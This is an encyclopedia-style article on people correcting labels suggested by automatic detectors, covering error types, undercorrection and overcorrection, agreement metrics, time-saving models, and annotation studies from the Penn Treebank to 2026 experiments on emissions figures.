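# Human correction of AI-generated labels

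## What people can correct in a machine's labels

In human correction of AI-generated labels, a person checks the labels that an automatic system has attached to text, images, speech or video, and changes the ones that are wrong. The automatic system, or *detector*, may be a small classifier trained for one job or a large language model, the type of general-purpose text system behind chatbots. A *suggested label* (called a pre-annotation in annotation studies) is one that the detector fills in before anyone has looked at the item. The *reviewer* then accepts, changes or deletes it, or adds another. In *labelling from scratch*, a person labels the item without seeing a suggestion. Correcting suggested labels has been standard in building language datasets since the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English text with grammatical labels. Ordinary software now offers it too, such as tools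 that let people fix the automatic captions on their own videos.

Correcting a machine's labels should take less work than labeling from scratch and give better labels than the machine alone. Whether it does depends a good deal on what kinds of errors the detector makes and whether the reviewer has a way to fix them.

### Four errors in one note

Take a hospital that wants to share its records with researchers and must first strip out whatever identifies a patient. A detector reads each note and marks names, dates and places for removal. Here is an invented note:

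> Thomas Hale came to St Mary's Hospital on 3 May with Parkinson's disease. His daughter Ruth will collect him.

Suppose the detector gets the date right and everything else wrong. It marks "Parkinson" as a patient's name, which is a false mark because the word refers to a disease. It also marks "St Mary's Hospital" as a patient's name, which is the right passage but the wrong category. It marks "Thomas" but not the surname that follows, so the boundary is misplaced and the surname stays visible. Finally, it makes an *omission* by leaving "Ruth" unmarked when it should have labelled the name.

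*De-identification of medical records using conditional random fields and long short-term memory* (2017) sorts the errors of a real detector for this job in the same way, as spurious, type, extent and missing. *NoiseBench* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) applies the scheme to named entity recognition, the task of marking the names of people, organisations and places in text. Its examples include "Sunday" marked as a name, "Swiss" marked as a location, "UN" marked where the organisation's name is longer, and "Olympic" missed. Crowd workers produced those labels, so people make these errors too.

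A label can also cover the wrong words and have the wrong type at once. *DeformAr* (2025) gives the example of "New York" labeled as a person when the correct label is "New York City", a location. The number of labels can be wrong too. Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala (2024), in *Annotation Errors and NER*, corrected a large English dataset of names by hand. They split "Lada Niva" into a company and a product, and merged "Roe" and "Wade", each labeled as a person, into the legal case "Roe v. Wade".

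Someone must decide what the right labels are before any of these can be called an error. These *reference labels*, which a scorer treats as true, rest partly on convention. The guidelines for the dataset that Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala corrected leave articles out of most names, so "White House" is right and "the White House" is a boundary error. A rule that included articles would reverse this. Boundaries are the least settled part of the scheme. *Extensive Error Analysis and a Learning-Based Evaluation of Medical Entity Recognition Systems* (2020) notes that some marks that overlap the reference label and have the right category are plainly wrong while others are quite acceptable, because people place boundaries subjectively and inconsistently.

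### What the reviewer is allowed to do

The narrowest interface lets a reviewer only approve or reject a label. *Built-in Recipes*, documentation for the annotation tool Prodigy, describes a mode in which the reviewer accepts a suggestion that is fully correct and rejects one that is "entirely or partially wrong". This is quick, and the tool can use the answers to update its detector, but a rejection doesn't record what was wrong. Prodigy has a separate step in which a person edits the answers by hand to produce complete labels.

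Interfaces with more options let the reviewer replace the value, move a boundary, or delete or add a mark. INCEpTION, a research tool for labelling text, has users "accept, reject or correct" suggestions (Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, *Final Report*). The same actions exist outside text. In *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues, 2025), reviewers copied suggested video segments onto their own timeline, then adjusted the start and end points and corrected the class. A suggestion counted only if the reviewer copied it, whereas a reviewer who leaves a pre-filled form unchanged accepts its values.

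Each error in the hospital note needs its own repair, and a reviewer who can only reject gets very different results from one error to the next:

| Machine error | Example | Action that repairs it | Effect of rejection alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| False mark | "Parkinson" as a patient | Delete the mark | Repairs it |
| Wrong category | Hospital as a patient | Replace the value | Leaves the hospital unlabelled |
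| Misplaced boundary | "Thomas" for "Thomas Hale" | Move the boundary | Leaves the whole name unlabelled |
| Omission | "Ruth" unmarked | Add a mark | None, as there is no mark to reject |

In the boundary row, the note exposed only the patient's surname before review, but it exposes the full name after the reviewer justifiably rejects the label.

The scope of an acceptance also matters. In *What is meaning of "fully correct" in NER active learning instructions?*, AbeHandler asked on Prodigy's support forum whether to accept a text in which the highlighted name was right but the detector had missed "Spain". In the accept-or-reject mode, a reviewer should accept it, because the decision concerns only the highlighted span. In Prodigy's manual correction mode, according to the forum thread *Little black cross vs big red cross*, a small cross removes a single mark, while the buttons at the bottom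 apply to the whole text. A stored "accept" may therefore mean that one mark is right or that someone has finished with the entire text, and anyone who later uses the data needs to know which.

### Undercorrection and overcorrection

A single suggestion has four possible outcomes, which Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) set out in *Bias in the Loop*. In their task, reviewers saw a table from a company report and an emissions figure "according to the AI". They chose "Correct" or "Incorrect", and some also had to type in the right figure.

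| | Suggestion is right | Suggestion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer accepts it** | Right label kept | Undercorrection |
| **Reviewer changes it** | Overcorrection | Error caught |

*Undercorrection* is accepting a suggested label that is wrong, and *overcorrection* is changing one that was right. Their rates use different denominators:

- Undercorrection rate = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ all wrong suggestions
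- Overcorrection rate = right suggestions changed ÷ all right suggestions

Suppose a detector makes 100 suggestions, 80 right and 20 wrong. The reviewer accepts 8 of the wrong ones and changes 4 of the right ones. The undercorrection rate is 8/20, or 40%, and the overcorrection rate is 4/80, or 5%. Review has caught 12 errors and introduced 4, which is a net improvement.

If the same reviewer checks a better detector, one that gets 960 of 1,000 suggestions right, the same two rates mean catching 24 of the 40 errors and spoiling 48 good labels. The dataset ends up with more errors than it had before the review. Even a low overcorrection rate can do a lot of damage when nearly all the labels are already right. Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer who accepts everything without reading has an overcorrection rate of zero but catches no errors.

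One cell of the table slightly overstates the reviewer's success. Beck and colleagues count a wrong suggestion as caught once the reviewer marks it incorrect, and they did not ask every participant for a replacement. In an editing tool, the reviewer may well replace one wrong value with another. A careful evaluation records both whether the reviewer changed the label and whether the new label is correct.

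### Why omissions fall outside the table

The table covers only labels that the machine suggested. It suggested none for "Ruth", so the reviewer has nothing to accept or change, and a reviewer could score perfectly on both rates while leaving every omission in place. The same split appears in the 2017 work on medical records, where the percentages for wrong types, wrong extents and spurious marks come from the detector's output, but the percentage for missing marks has to come from the reference labels.

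Omissions are harder to find and count than false labels. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which concerns labels that a language model assigns to whole items for statistical research, explains why. The flagged items usually form a small group, so reading a sample of them quickly shows how many are false. The misses make up a few percent of a much larger unflagged group, so a random sample from that group contains mostly items that were correctly left unflagged. Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala could not find overlooked names systematically when making their own corrections, because their search methods started from names that already had a label. They added the overlooked names they happened to notice.

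An interface can help reviewers catch some missing labels by asking them to judge texts in which the model labeled nothing. Prodigy's accept-or-reject mode includes such texts, and the reviewer accepts one if it contains nothing to label and rejects it otherwise. This does not help when the model labels three items in a text correctly and misses a fourth.

### Precision, recall, F1 and agreement

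*Precision* is the share of the detector's labels that are right. In the example with 100 suggestions, 80 are right, so precision is 80/100 = 0.80.

*Recall* is the share of the needed labels that the detector produced. If 160 passages in the documents need a label and the detector correctly labels 80 of them, recall is 80/160 = 0.50.

*F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here that is 2 × 0.80 × 0.50 ÷ 1.30, or about 0.62. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower number than an ordinary average is, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by marking only the few passages it is most confident about.

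Under strict scoring, a misplaced boundary counts as two errors. If the detector marks "Thomas" instead of "Thomas Hale", the wrong mark lowers precision and the missed name lowers recall. Suppose that 8 of the 20 wrong suggestions are false marks and 12 have a wrong category or boundary. A flawless reviewer who can do anything except add marks would delete the 8 and correct the 12. Precision would rise to 92/92 = 1.00, but recall would reach only 92/160 = 0.575, because 68 passages never had a suggestion.

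*Agreement* is how often independent reviewers give the same label. If two people label 100 items and match on 90, their observed agreement is 0.90. Some of those matches would happen by chance, so researchers often report kappa. *Classifying Chinese Questions Related to Health Care Posted by Consumers* gives its formula as observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. With chance agreement of 0.50, the kappa here is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. But if one label is common and each reviewer gives it to 90% of the items, chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa falls to 0.44, even though observed agreement is still 0.90.

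Kappa works poorly for marks in running text because the passages that both reviewers left unmarked can't be counted. *F-measure* (2025) describes the usual alternative, which is to use F1 as a measure of agreement. If one reviewer marks 10 passages, another marks 8, and 6 are identical, F1 is 2 × 6 ÷ (10 + 8), or 0.67.

Labels can be wrong even when agreement is high. *Evaluating human versus machine learning performance in classifying research abstracts* states that reliability measures only whether classifiers agree with one another. Beck and colleagues point out that reviewers who have all seen the same suggested label may agree because of it.

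### Anchoring and over-reliance

*Anchoring* is the influence of a displayed value on a person's judgement. It can affect even an attentive reviewer who changes the value. For example, a reviewer shown a video segment that starts at 0:40 might move the start to 0:44, but would have chosen 0:52 from scratch. *Over-reliance* is accepting the detector's output when the person's own judgement, or a closer look, would have been better. Habit can contribute to it. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), which covers the labelling of objects in images, attributes the tendency to confirm a proposed class partly to clear cases outnumbering ambiguous ones, so that annotators settle into a pace or lose focus. An accepted error does not by itself prove either effect, since the reviewer may not have known the answer and might have made the same mistake without seeing the detector's output.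 To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter needs to compare reviewers with people who label from scratch.

### Paid annotators and ordinary users

The evidence on correction often mixes two settings. In one, paid annotators build a dataset. They work through every item in a batch, usually under written guidelines, and seldom care which label an item gets. In the other, users fix labels that affect them, such as the wrong name under a family photograph or a filter's "prohibited" label on a marketplace listing. Users see only their own items and correct a label when they notice it and think it worth the trouble. They may know things no annotator could, such as who is in the photograph. They may also want a false label, as the seller of a prohibited product would.

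An annotator who finishes a batch and leaves a label unchanged has in a sense approved it, though perhaps carelessly, while a user who leaves a label unchanged may simply not have looked at it.

Most experiments study paid annotators or people doing similar work. Beck and colleagues recruited crowdworkers, and they warn that motivation, bias and performance may differ substantially among researchers, student assistants, volunteers and domain experts. Gutiérrez and colleagues used volunteers, but they were people at a university who had attended a training session and were labelling footage chosen for them, so they were much closer to annotators than to someone correcting their own captions. Applying these experiments' error rates to ordinary users is therefore guesswork, and it isn't obvious whether the rates would be too high or too low.

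## When editing is faster than labelling from scratch

Organisations that pay annotators usually show them suggested labels to save time. This often works, but annotators must read every suggestion, including the correct ones, and fixing a wrong one can take longer than labelling from scratch.

### A simple time model

Let *r* be the time a reviewer needs to read and check one suggested label, *c* the extra time to repair a wrong one, and *s* the time to produce a label from scratch. If a share *e* of the suggestions is wrong, editing takes r + e × c per label on average. It is faster than labelling from scratch when

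e < (s − r) ÷ c

Suppose that reading a suggestion (r) takes 2 seconds, correcting a wrong one (c) takes another 10, and labelling from scratch (s) takes 6. The break-even error rate is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.40, so editing is faster as long as fewer than 40% of the suggestions are wrong. If 10% are wrong, editing takes an average of 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3 seconds per label, half the time it takes to label from scratch. Even if every suggestion were right, reading each one would still take 2 seconds, so editing can save at most two thirds of the time.

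The price of an edit moves the threshold a long way. With r and s unchanged:

| Time to repair a wrong label (c) | Break-even error rate | Time per label if 20% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 100% | 2.8 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 40% | 4 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 20% | 6 seconds |
| 40 seconds | 10% | 10 seconds |

A reviewer who can replace a wrong value with one keystroke is near the top of this table. A reviewer who has to delete a mark, redraw it and search a long menu for the category is nearer the bottom, and may take longer than labelling from scratch even with a detector that is right 80% of the time.

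*s* includes both the time spent deciding on a label and the time spent entering it. A correct suggestion saves the entry time, but it saves some of the decision time only if checking an answer is quicker than finding one. If a task takes 27 seconds of thought and 3 seconds of clicking, and checking takes just as much thought, even a perfect detector saves only 3 of the 30 seconds, or 10%.

The model works poorly for labels the AI missed. Finding and adding one takes about as long as labelling from scratch, and a reviewer looking for them has to read the whole text, which brings r closer to s. The model also assumes that the reviewer repairs every wrong label. A reviewer who accepts every label without reading it is very fast, so a time saving means little without a measure of label quality.

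### Grammatical tags

The Penn Treebank project tested editing before adopting it. The task was part-of-speech tagging, or labelling each word as a noun, an adjective, a past-tense verb and so on. Marcus, Santorini and Magerman (1990), in *First Steps Towards an Annotated Database of American English*, had four annotators with graduate training in linguistics tag four texts by hand and then correct a program's tags in four others. Each text had about 2,000 words.

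Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz (1993) reported that annotators took an average of 44 minutes per 1,000 words to tag text by hand and 20 minutes to correct automatically generated tags. The medians were 42 and 22 minutes. Annotators disagreed with one another on 7.2% of the words when they tagged by hand and on 4.1% when they corrected tags.

The effect on accuracy is less clear than it appears in the 1990 summary, which gives error rates of about 6% for tagging and 3% for correcting. Averaged over all the texts, the rates are 5.4% and 4.0%, a fall of about a quarter. The correcting rate drops to 3.0% only when one scientific text is excluded, which was full of a symbol standing for formulas that the guidelines didn't cover. The more careful 1993 account gives hand tagging an error rate about 50% higher than correcting.

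Every annotator tagged by hand first, so practice may have made correcting faster. Their training had also included fifteen hours of correcting and only six of tagging. Three of the four share their initials with the report's authors, and one of those three had designed the tags. Still, these advantages seem too small to explain a twofold difference. The annotators also kept up their speed over roughly the next 400,000 words, averaging 18 minutes per 1,000 words, excluding idle time.

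The program whose tags they corrected was fairly good, disagreeing with the reference labels on 7.8% of the words. Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, asked how good a tagger has to be. They trained one tagger eight times, on between 10 and 37,990 Penn Treebank sentences, and got accuracies from 66.5% to 96.4%. Two annotators then worked on other sentences from the Treebank.

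Labelling ten sentences from scratch took one annotator about 7.5 minutes and the other 11.5. With suggestions from the best tagger, both needed about 2.5 minutes, savings of 67% and 78%. The two sets of times come from different sentences. Practice can't explain the gap, because the annotators did the timed editing before the timed work from scratch. Part of the gap is due to their software, a plain text editor in which labelling from scratch meant typing a tag after every word or using search-and-replace for the common ones.

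Only the worst of the eight taggers made editing significantly slower than the others did. Fort and Sagot explain this by splitting editing time into reading and correcting, as the model above does. Reading takes about as long whatever the quality of the tags, while correction time grows with the number of errors. Once errors are few, reading takes up most of the time and a better tagger hardly helps. They place that point between 66.5% and 81.6% accuracy. This threshold differs from the break-even point with labelling from scratch, since even the worst tagger might have saved time over starting without tags.

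The 81.6% tagger needed only 50 training sentences, so a team working on a language with few resources could start editing almost at once. The evidence is thin, though, because each tagger tagged only two sets of ten sentences, which gives four timings across the two annotators. Each set contains about 200 words, so moving from the best tagger to the 81.6% one adds about 30 wrong tags to each set. Correcting them very likely takes extra time, and more timings would probably have shown a difference.

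Fort and Sagot also compared the accuracy of each annotator's work with and without suggestions:

| Annotator | Accuracy of suggestions | From scratch | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 81.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Experienced | 96.4% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Less experienced | 81.6% | 94.6% | 95.2% |
| Less experienced | 96.4% | 94.1% | 97.1% |

The less experienced annotator gained three points with the best tagger. The experienced one lost more than two points with the poorer tagger, and made mistakes so obvious that Fort and Sagot attributed them to lapses in concentration. Both annotators said they had concentrated harder without suggestions. With the best tagger, the experienced annotator also made fewer random errors but more systematic ones, such as labelling past participles as adjectives, as the tagger tended to do.

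Each row of the table covers only 25 sentences. The experienced annotator's loss of accuracy amounts to about a dozen words, and the other annotator's small gain with the poorer tagger to about three. The results are a warning that suggestions can make a good annotator worse, but the sample is too small to estimate how often this happens.

### Harder judgements

*Assessing the benefits of partial automatic pre-labeling for frame-semantic annotation* (Rehbein, Ruppenhofer and Sporleder, 2009) tested editing on a task that takes much more thought than tagging a word as a noun. A *frame* is the type of scene that a word brings to mind. "Collaborate" evokes a scene with partners and a joint undertaking. The annotator decides which frame a verb evokes in a sentence, then marks who or what fills each role in it. The distinctions can be fine, and the verb "look" alone had four possible frames.

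Six annotators labelled 360 sentences in three batches. For one batch, they had no suggestions. For another, they had frames from a real detector, whose F1 was between 0.63 and 0.70. For the third, they had mostly correct frames to which the researchers had added errors by hand, with an F1 between 0.88 and 0.93. The order varied between pairs of annotators.

Averaging the published times for each person gives 107.5 minutes without suggestions, 104.5 with the real detector and 95 with the doctored frames. These differences were not statistically significant, but quality improved significantly, and all six annotators chose frames more accurately with the doctored suggestions than with none.

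Rehbein and colleagues point out that working out which frame is right takes much more effort than picking it from a menu, and a reviewer has to do the same thinking to check a suggestion. Reviewing a suggestion (r) therefore took nearly as long as labelling from scratch (s). The measured time also included marking the roles, for which annotators had no suggestions, so even perfect frame suggestions could have saved only part of it.

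This doesn't prove that the saving was zero. Five of the six were faster with the doctored frames than with none, and the sixth had started with the doctored frames, while still learning the task. With so few people, a real saving of 10% could easily go unnoticed. The journal version, *Is it worth the effort?* (Rehbein, Ruppenhofer and Sporleder, 2012), again reported better quality and no conclusive evidence of a speed-up.

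A newer detector gave a similar result. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting*, Belcavello, Matos and colleagues (2025) had five annotators label frames in Brazilian television news, first from scratch and then by editing the output of LOME. LOME is a frame detector built on a language model. The average time per sentence fell from 14.96 to 12.97 minutes, or 13%, but editing was slower in seven of the twelve documents (in one, by a hundredth of a minute). Reviewers accepted fewer than 7% of the suggestions unchanged, and most of the rest needed a new frame or different roles.

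The edited documents had 160 labelled frames on average, against 129 for those labelled from scratch, so the time per frame fell by more than the time per sentence. A team that wants fuller labelling might find editing worthwhile even though each sentence takes nearly as long. LOME dates from 2021 and uses an older type of language model. Labels from a current model might need fewer repairs, but annotators would still have to think about each frame to check it.

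The same divide can appear within a single job. In *Using Nonexperts for Annotating Pharmacokinetic Drug-Drug Interaction Mentions in Product Labeling* (2016), Hochheiser, Ning and colleagues asked people to find statements about drug interactions in the official information for medicines. Drug names suggested by an automatic detector may have made the work easier. When the detector also suggested whole interactions, which involve deciding which drug affects which and whether the text affirms or denies the effect, participants found the interface harder to use and their average F1 fell. Some of the fall may have had other causes, because only one expert and three non-experts finished, everyone did the tasks in the same order, and scores stayed low in a final round without suggestions.

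Schroeder and colleagues, who tested suggestions from large language models on subjective labels, found no speed-up either.

### Transcripts, translations and summaries

Typing takes up much of the time in transcription, so correcting a machine transcript can save a lot of work. The usual measure of the transcript's quality is the *word error rate*, which is the number of words substituted, dropped or wrongly inserted, divided by the number of words spoken.

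Gaur, Lasecki and colleagues (2016), in *The effects of automatic speech recognition quality on human transcription latency*, studied when editing a machine transcript stops being worthwhile. They gave crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk machine transcripts of varying quality. In two studies, editing the transcript was worse than typing from scratch unless its word error rate was under 30%. They also warn that transcribers may not realise when a transcript is too inaccurate to be useful.

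*Optimizing Computer-Assisted Transcription Quality with Iterative User Interfaces* (Sperber, Neubig and colleagues, 2016) reports a much higher threshold. Nine transcribers, ranging from trained linguists to crowd workers, worked on short passages of recorded talks where the speech recogniser had low confidence. Editing was about twice as fast as typing from scratch, and was slower only when more than 67% of the words needed typing.

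Their estimates fit the time model closely. Typing a word took 3.9 seconds. Each word in the passage also took 0.91 seconds when people typed from scratch and 1.81 seconds when they edited, since editors have to check the text and move around in it. So s is 4.81, r is 1.81 and c is 3.9, which gives a break-even of 77%. A slightly different version of their model produced the 67%.

A threshold of 30% implies that fixing a wrong word takes more than three times as much time as a correct word saves. At 67%, it takes about one and a half times as much. Sperber and colleagues used passages of at most 15 words, where errors are easy to find, which may explain part of the difference. Their editors also changed only about 18% of the words on average, so the 67% comes from extending a straight line well beyond the typical passage. For someone deciding when to show a machine transcript, 30% is the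 safer figure. Professional stenographers in an earlier Japanese study, which Sperber and colleagues cite, said they preferred to type from scratch once the error rate passed 25%.

The fastest method may also not be the most accurate. Sperber and colleagues tried a third method, in which people saw the machine transcript but had to retype every word. When the transcript's word error rate was above 20–30%, retyping gave more accurate results than editing, though editing was still faster. Typing without seeing the transcript was the least accurate method, with an estimated word error rate of 21.2%, compared with 13.1% after editing and 17.6% in the unedited machine transcript. That poor result was mostly due to the crowd workers.

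Speech recognition has improved much since 2016, so clear recordings now rarely come near these thresholds, but noisy ones still can. A transcriber's times also vary during the day. *Transcribing Against Time* (2017) reports that fatigue and familiarity with the topic strongly influence how transcribers work, so a break-even point measured in the first hour of work may not hold in the fifth.

Translators have edited machine output for years under the name *post-editing*. *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization* (Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier research, which found that post-editing raises productivity and improves the translation, especially when the machine's version is good. Longer segments take more effort, because the editor has to find the errors and plan the repairs. Some research has since tried to automate post-editing, and *Do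 LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (2026) tests language models as the editors. Labelling the errors in a translation involves less typing and more judging than post-editing, and the savings from earlier labels have been as small as 12% and 2%.

Lai and colleagues hired 72 people with experience in writing, journalism or communication to each summarise ten news articles or ten Reddit posts. Some wrote from scratch, some edited summaries by a language model of the time, and some edited summaries that a person had written earlier.

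| Text | From scratch | Editing a machine summary | Editing a human summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 2.73 minutes | 2.69 minutes | 3.29 minutes |
| News articles | 4.05 minutes | 3.49 minutes | 4.10 minutes |

For Reddit posts, editing the machine summary saved no time. Editing the human summaries, which the posters had written quickly, was significantly slower than writing from scratch, and several of them contained details that weren't in the post. Separate raters also preferred the summaries that people had written from scratch. For news, editing the machine summary was 14% faster than writing from scratch and the results were about as good, but the time difference was not statistically significant.

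Based on the participants' reading speeds, a Reddit post took only about 45 seconds to read, so editing could have saved plenty of writing time. But one editor ignored the suggestions, and others rewrote good summaries to suit their own style. How much people changed a suggested summary was not strongly related to its quality. News readers may have gained more because half of them lacked background on subjects such as cricket or British politics, and the suggestion gave them somewhere to start.

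Lai and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which three physicians produced clinical notes faster by editing notes written by other physicians or by a machine than by writing them from scratch.

### Video and medical records

Suggested segments can save people the work of marking where each event in a video starts and ends, but they still have to watch the video. Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 18 volunteers five videos each with suggested segments and five without, and half the volunteers started with the suggestions. With suggestions, the average time fell from 190 to 146 seconds, or 23%.

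The headline saving of 35% is the median for the 13 of the 18 volunteers (72%) who were faster when editing, so it excludes the five who were not. The gap between editing and labelling from scratch widened when the researchers left out each person's first four videos, which suggests that people had to learn to check a segment instead of redoing it.

Volunteers with suggestions also agreed more with one another (0.67, against 0.62 for those without, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Both groups agreed about equally (0.64 and 0.63) with the consensus of all six people who had labelled each video. Half of the labels in that consensus came from people who had seen suggestions, so comparing the groups with it is a weak test of whether the suggestions misled them.

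The removal of identifying details from medical records, the job in the hospital example, shows how much the size of a saving depends on the comparison. Jonnagaddala, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification*, prepared 2,100 Australian pathology reports with two annotators and used a different procedure for each third:

| Procedure for 700 reports | Total time |
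|---|---|
| One annotator labels from scratch, the other reviews | 37.4 hours |
| Both label from scratch separately, then settle differences | 55.2 hours |
| Annotators work from labels by a rule-based detector | 27.75 hours |

Labelling with suggestions took half as long as double labelling, but only 26% less time than labelling and review. The first annotator's hours, which are a cleaner comparison, fell by more than half, from 24.65 and 25.9 for the two batches labelled from scratch to 10.8 for the batch with suggestions. The total fell by less because the two annotators still spent 9.75 hours working together, the same as after double labelling.

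The annotators' labels matched the final version slightly better with labelling and review (0.978) than with suggestions (0.971) or double labelling (0.966). Jonnagaddala and colleagues recommend labelling and review as the best compromise between time and quality.

They also adapted the detector to Australian records and treated the time for this as minimal. The simple model leaves out set-up time, which is fixed regardless of the number of labels. If set-up takes F hours and editing then saves d hours per label, editing saves time overall only after F/d labels. In this case, ten hours of adapting the detector would have cancelled the 9.65-hour advantage over labelling and review, at least for the first 700 reports.

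Other teams got different results on the same type of task. Jonnagaddala and colleagues cite a French project in which suggestions improved quality but saved no time overall, and an English one that found no significant change in quality or time.

### Timing studies from 2026

Suggestions from large language models have reduced labelling time in some studies. *AnnoABSA* (2026) timed eight people as they identified each aspect of a product or service that a writer commented on and recorded the sentiment. With suggestions, the average time per example fell by 30.5%, from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds, a statistically significant difference. The paper calls this modest compared with other recent results, which include reductions of 73% for labelling propaganda in tweets and 36% for X-ray images.

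In *CitiLink-Minutes*, Campos and colleagues (2026) labelled the minutes of municipal meetings. In a pilot, metadata suggestions from a language model saved roughly two hours per document. The pilot also trained the annotators, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

Editing saves the most time when labels have to be drawn. In image segmentation, an annotator traces the outline of every region, which takes far longer than deciding what the region is. *Speeding up the annotation process in semantic segmentation industrial applications* (2026) found that editing a model's outlines took 73–84% less time than drawing from scratch. This held even for a type of image where the suggestions were poor, overlapping the correct regions by only 32% on average (the area they shared divided by the total area they covered together). An error rate alone can therefore understate how much time editing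 saves, because a label that is wrong by a strict score can still contain a lot of usable work.

Practice can make editing look more promising. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) retrained a medieval Latin parser, which labels the grammatical links between words, on corrections to its output over nine rounds. The share of words that needed correcting fell from 54% to between 14% and 18%, and the time per sentence fell from 2.57 to 0.50 minutes.

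The better parser can't account for all of the 81% fall in time. Corrections fell by at most 74%, so even if all the time had gone into making them, it should have fallen by no more than 74%. The annotator must also have become quicker, or the later sentences must have been easier. People may also check less carefully once the suggestions look good. *Pre-annotation Matters* (Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff) compared three detectors on an Alsatian dialect and found that annotators adapted their correction effort to how good they thought the suggestions were.

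The order of the work can also inflate the measured time saving. In *GAIDA* (2026), one annotator labelled scanned documents by hand and, a week later, labelled the same documents with machine assistance. *GAIDA* acknowledges that familiarity may have affected the times. A team running its own pilot can easily avoid this problem by giving each person different items in the two conditions and having half the people start with editing, as Gutiérrez and colleagues did.

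## How many wrong labels people catch, and how many right ones they spoil

Editing a detector's labels can save a lot of time but leave the dataset worse than it was before the edits, as in the earlier example, where the detector got 960 of 1,000 suggestions right. A short formula shows when edits start to make a dataset worse.

### The error left after editing

Let *e* be the detector's error rate, *u* the undercorrection rate and *o* the overcorrection rate. Some labels are still wrong after review because the reviewer accepted them, and these make up e × u of the total. Others were right until the reviewer changed them, and these make up (1 − e) × o. Together:

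error after editing = e·u + (1 − e)·o

The formula assumes that a reviewer who catches a wrong label always puts the right one in its place. With an undercorrection rate of 30% and an overcorrection rate of 5%, it gives these results:

| Detector's accuracy | Wrong labels accepted | Right labels spoiled | Accuracy after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6% | 4% | 90% |
| 90% | 3% | 4.5% | 92.5% |
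| 97% | 0.9% | 4.85% | 94.25% |
| 100% | 0% | 5% | 95% |

Review adds 2.5 points to the accuracy of the 90% detector and takes 2.75 points from the 97% one.

Editing improves the labels only if e is greater than e·u + (1 − e)·o. Moving the terms in e to one side gives e × (1 − u + o) > o, so the break-even error rate is

e = o ÷ (1 − u + o)

In this example, the break-even error rate is 0.05/0.75, or about 6.7%. If the detector's error rate is lower than that, these reviewers will spoil more labels than they fix.

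Overcorrection matters more when the detector is better. If training halved undercorrection, the 97% detector's labels would be 94.7% correct after editing, a loss of 2.3 points. If it halved overcorrection instead, they would be 96.7% correct, a loss of 0.3 points.

If reviewers replace a tenth of the errors they catch with another wrong value, the 90% detector ends at 91.8% instead of 92.5%. A bigger problem is that the formula treats u and o as fixed, when both probably change with the detector. Reviewers who rarely meet an error may stop looking for one, which would raise undercorrection and lower overcorrection. The formula also counts every error equally, but a hospital removing names from its records might accept spoiling twenty harmless words to catch one more patient's name.

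Few studies measure both rates on labels already known to be right or wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), which looks for wrong labels in image collections, had one annotator review 29 such labels. The annotator passed 4 of the 14 wrong ones (29%) and rejected none of the 15 right ones. Fifteen right labels are too few to show that the overcorrection rate is zero, because someone who spoils one right label in ten would still get through 15 without a mistake about a fifth of the time. Review with no overcorrection helps however accurate the detector is, but a reviewer who spoiled one right label in ten and missed 29% of the wrong ones would lower the accuracy of any detector that was already more than about 88% accurate. Measuring a low overcorrection rate takes hundreds of right labels.

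### Checking emissions figures

In the largest experiment on both rates, Beck and colleagues had 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States check emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each person saw ten tables. The researchers had written the "AI" figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong and why. They modelled the planted errors on mistakes that language models had made in the same type of work.

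Companies report greenhouse gas emissions in three "scopes": direct emissions, emissions from the electricity they buy, and other indirect emissions from their supply chains and products. A suggested figure could be for the wrong year or scope, contain a slip such as two confused digits, or break a rule for valid figures. For instance, a figure had to cover the whole company and be in tonnes.

| Planted error | Share caught |
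|---|---|
| Slip in the number | 82% |
| Figure for another year or scope | about 77% |
| Figure that breaks the rules | 31% |

A reviewer can catch the first two types by comparing the suggestion with the table. To catch the third, the reviewer has to understand the rules. Most people didn't catch it, even though a tutorial had explained the rules and they stayed at the bottom of every screen.

Difficult cases also led people to spoil right labels. The figure suggested for a table from BlackBerry was correct, but to see this, people had to know the difference between two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity. One uses the average emissions of the local grid, and the other uses those of the supply the company has contracted for. 79% of people rejected the figure. An overcorrection rate of 5% may therefore hide a few right labels that most people reject.

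Beck and colleagues also varied three conditions at random, which made eight groups:

- Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one, while the rest only had to click "Incorrect".
- Half saw three right suggestions first, and half saw three wrong ones.
- Half could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of the £1.95 everyone received, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

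The scores covered only the other seven tables, which came in random order. Four of their suggestions were wrong and three were right.

People who were required to type in a correction rejected fewer suggestions, so they accepted more of the wrong ones but spoiled fewer of the right ones. In their abstract, Beck and colleagues emphasise the wrong suggestions, writing that the requirement "reduced human engagement" and made people more likely to accept them. Accuracy was nonetheless slightly higher with the requirement (68%) than without it (66%). This difference was statistically significant, but accuracy was no different in a regression that took account of people's age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes and time on the task.

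Accepting more undercorrection in exchange for less overcorrection could improve most real datasets. In a set with four wrong suggestions and three right ones, accuracy stays level if undercorrection rises by 3 points while overcorrection falls by 4. With a detector that is right 90% of the time, the same changes would raise accuracy by 3.3 points, because far more of the suggested labels are right. The trade would be a bad one only where a missed error does much more harm than a spoiled label.

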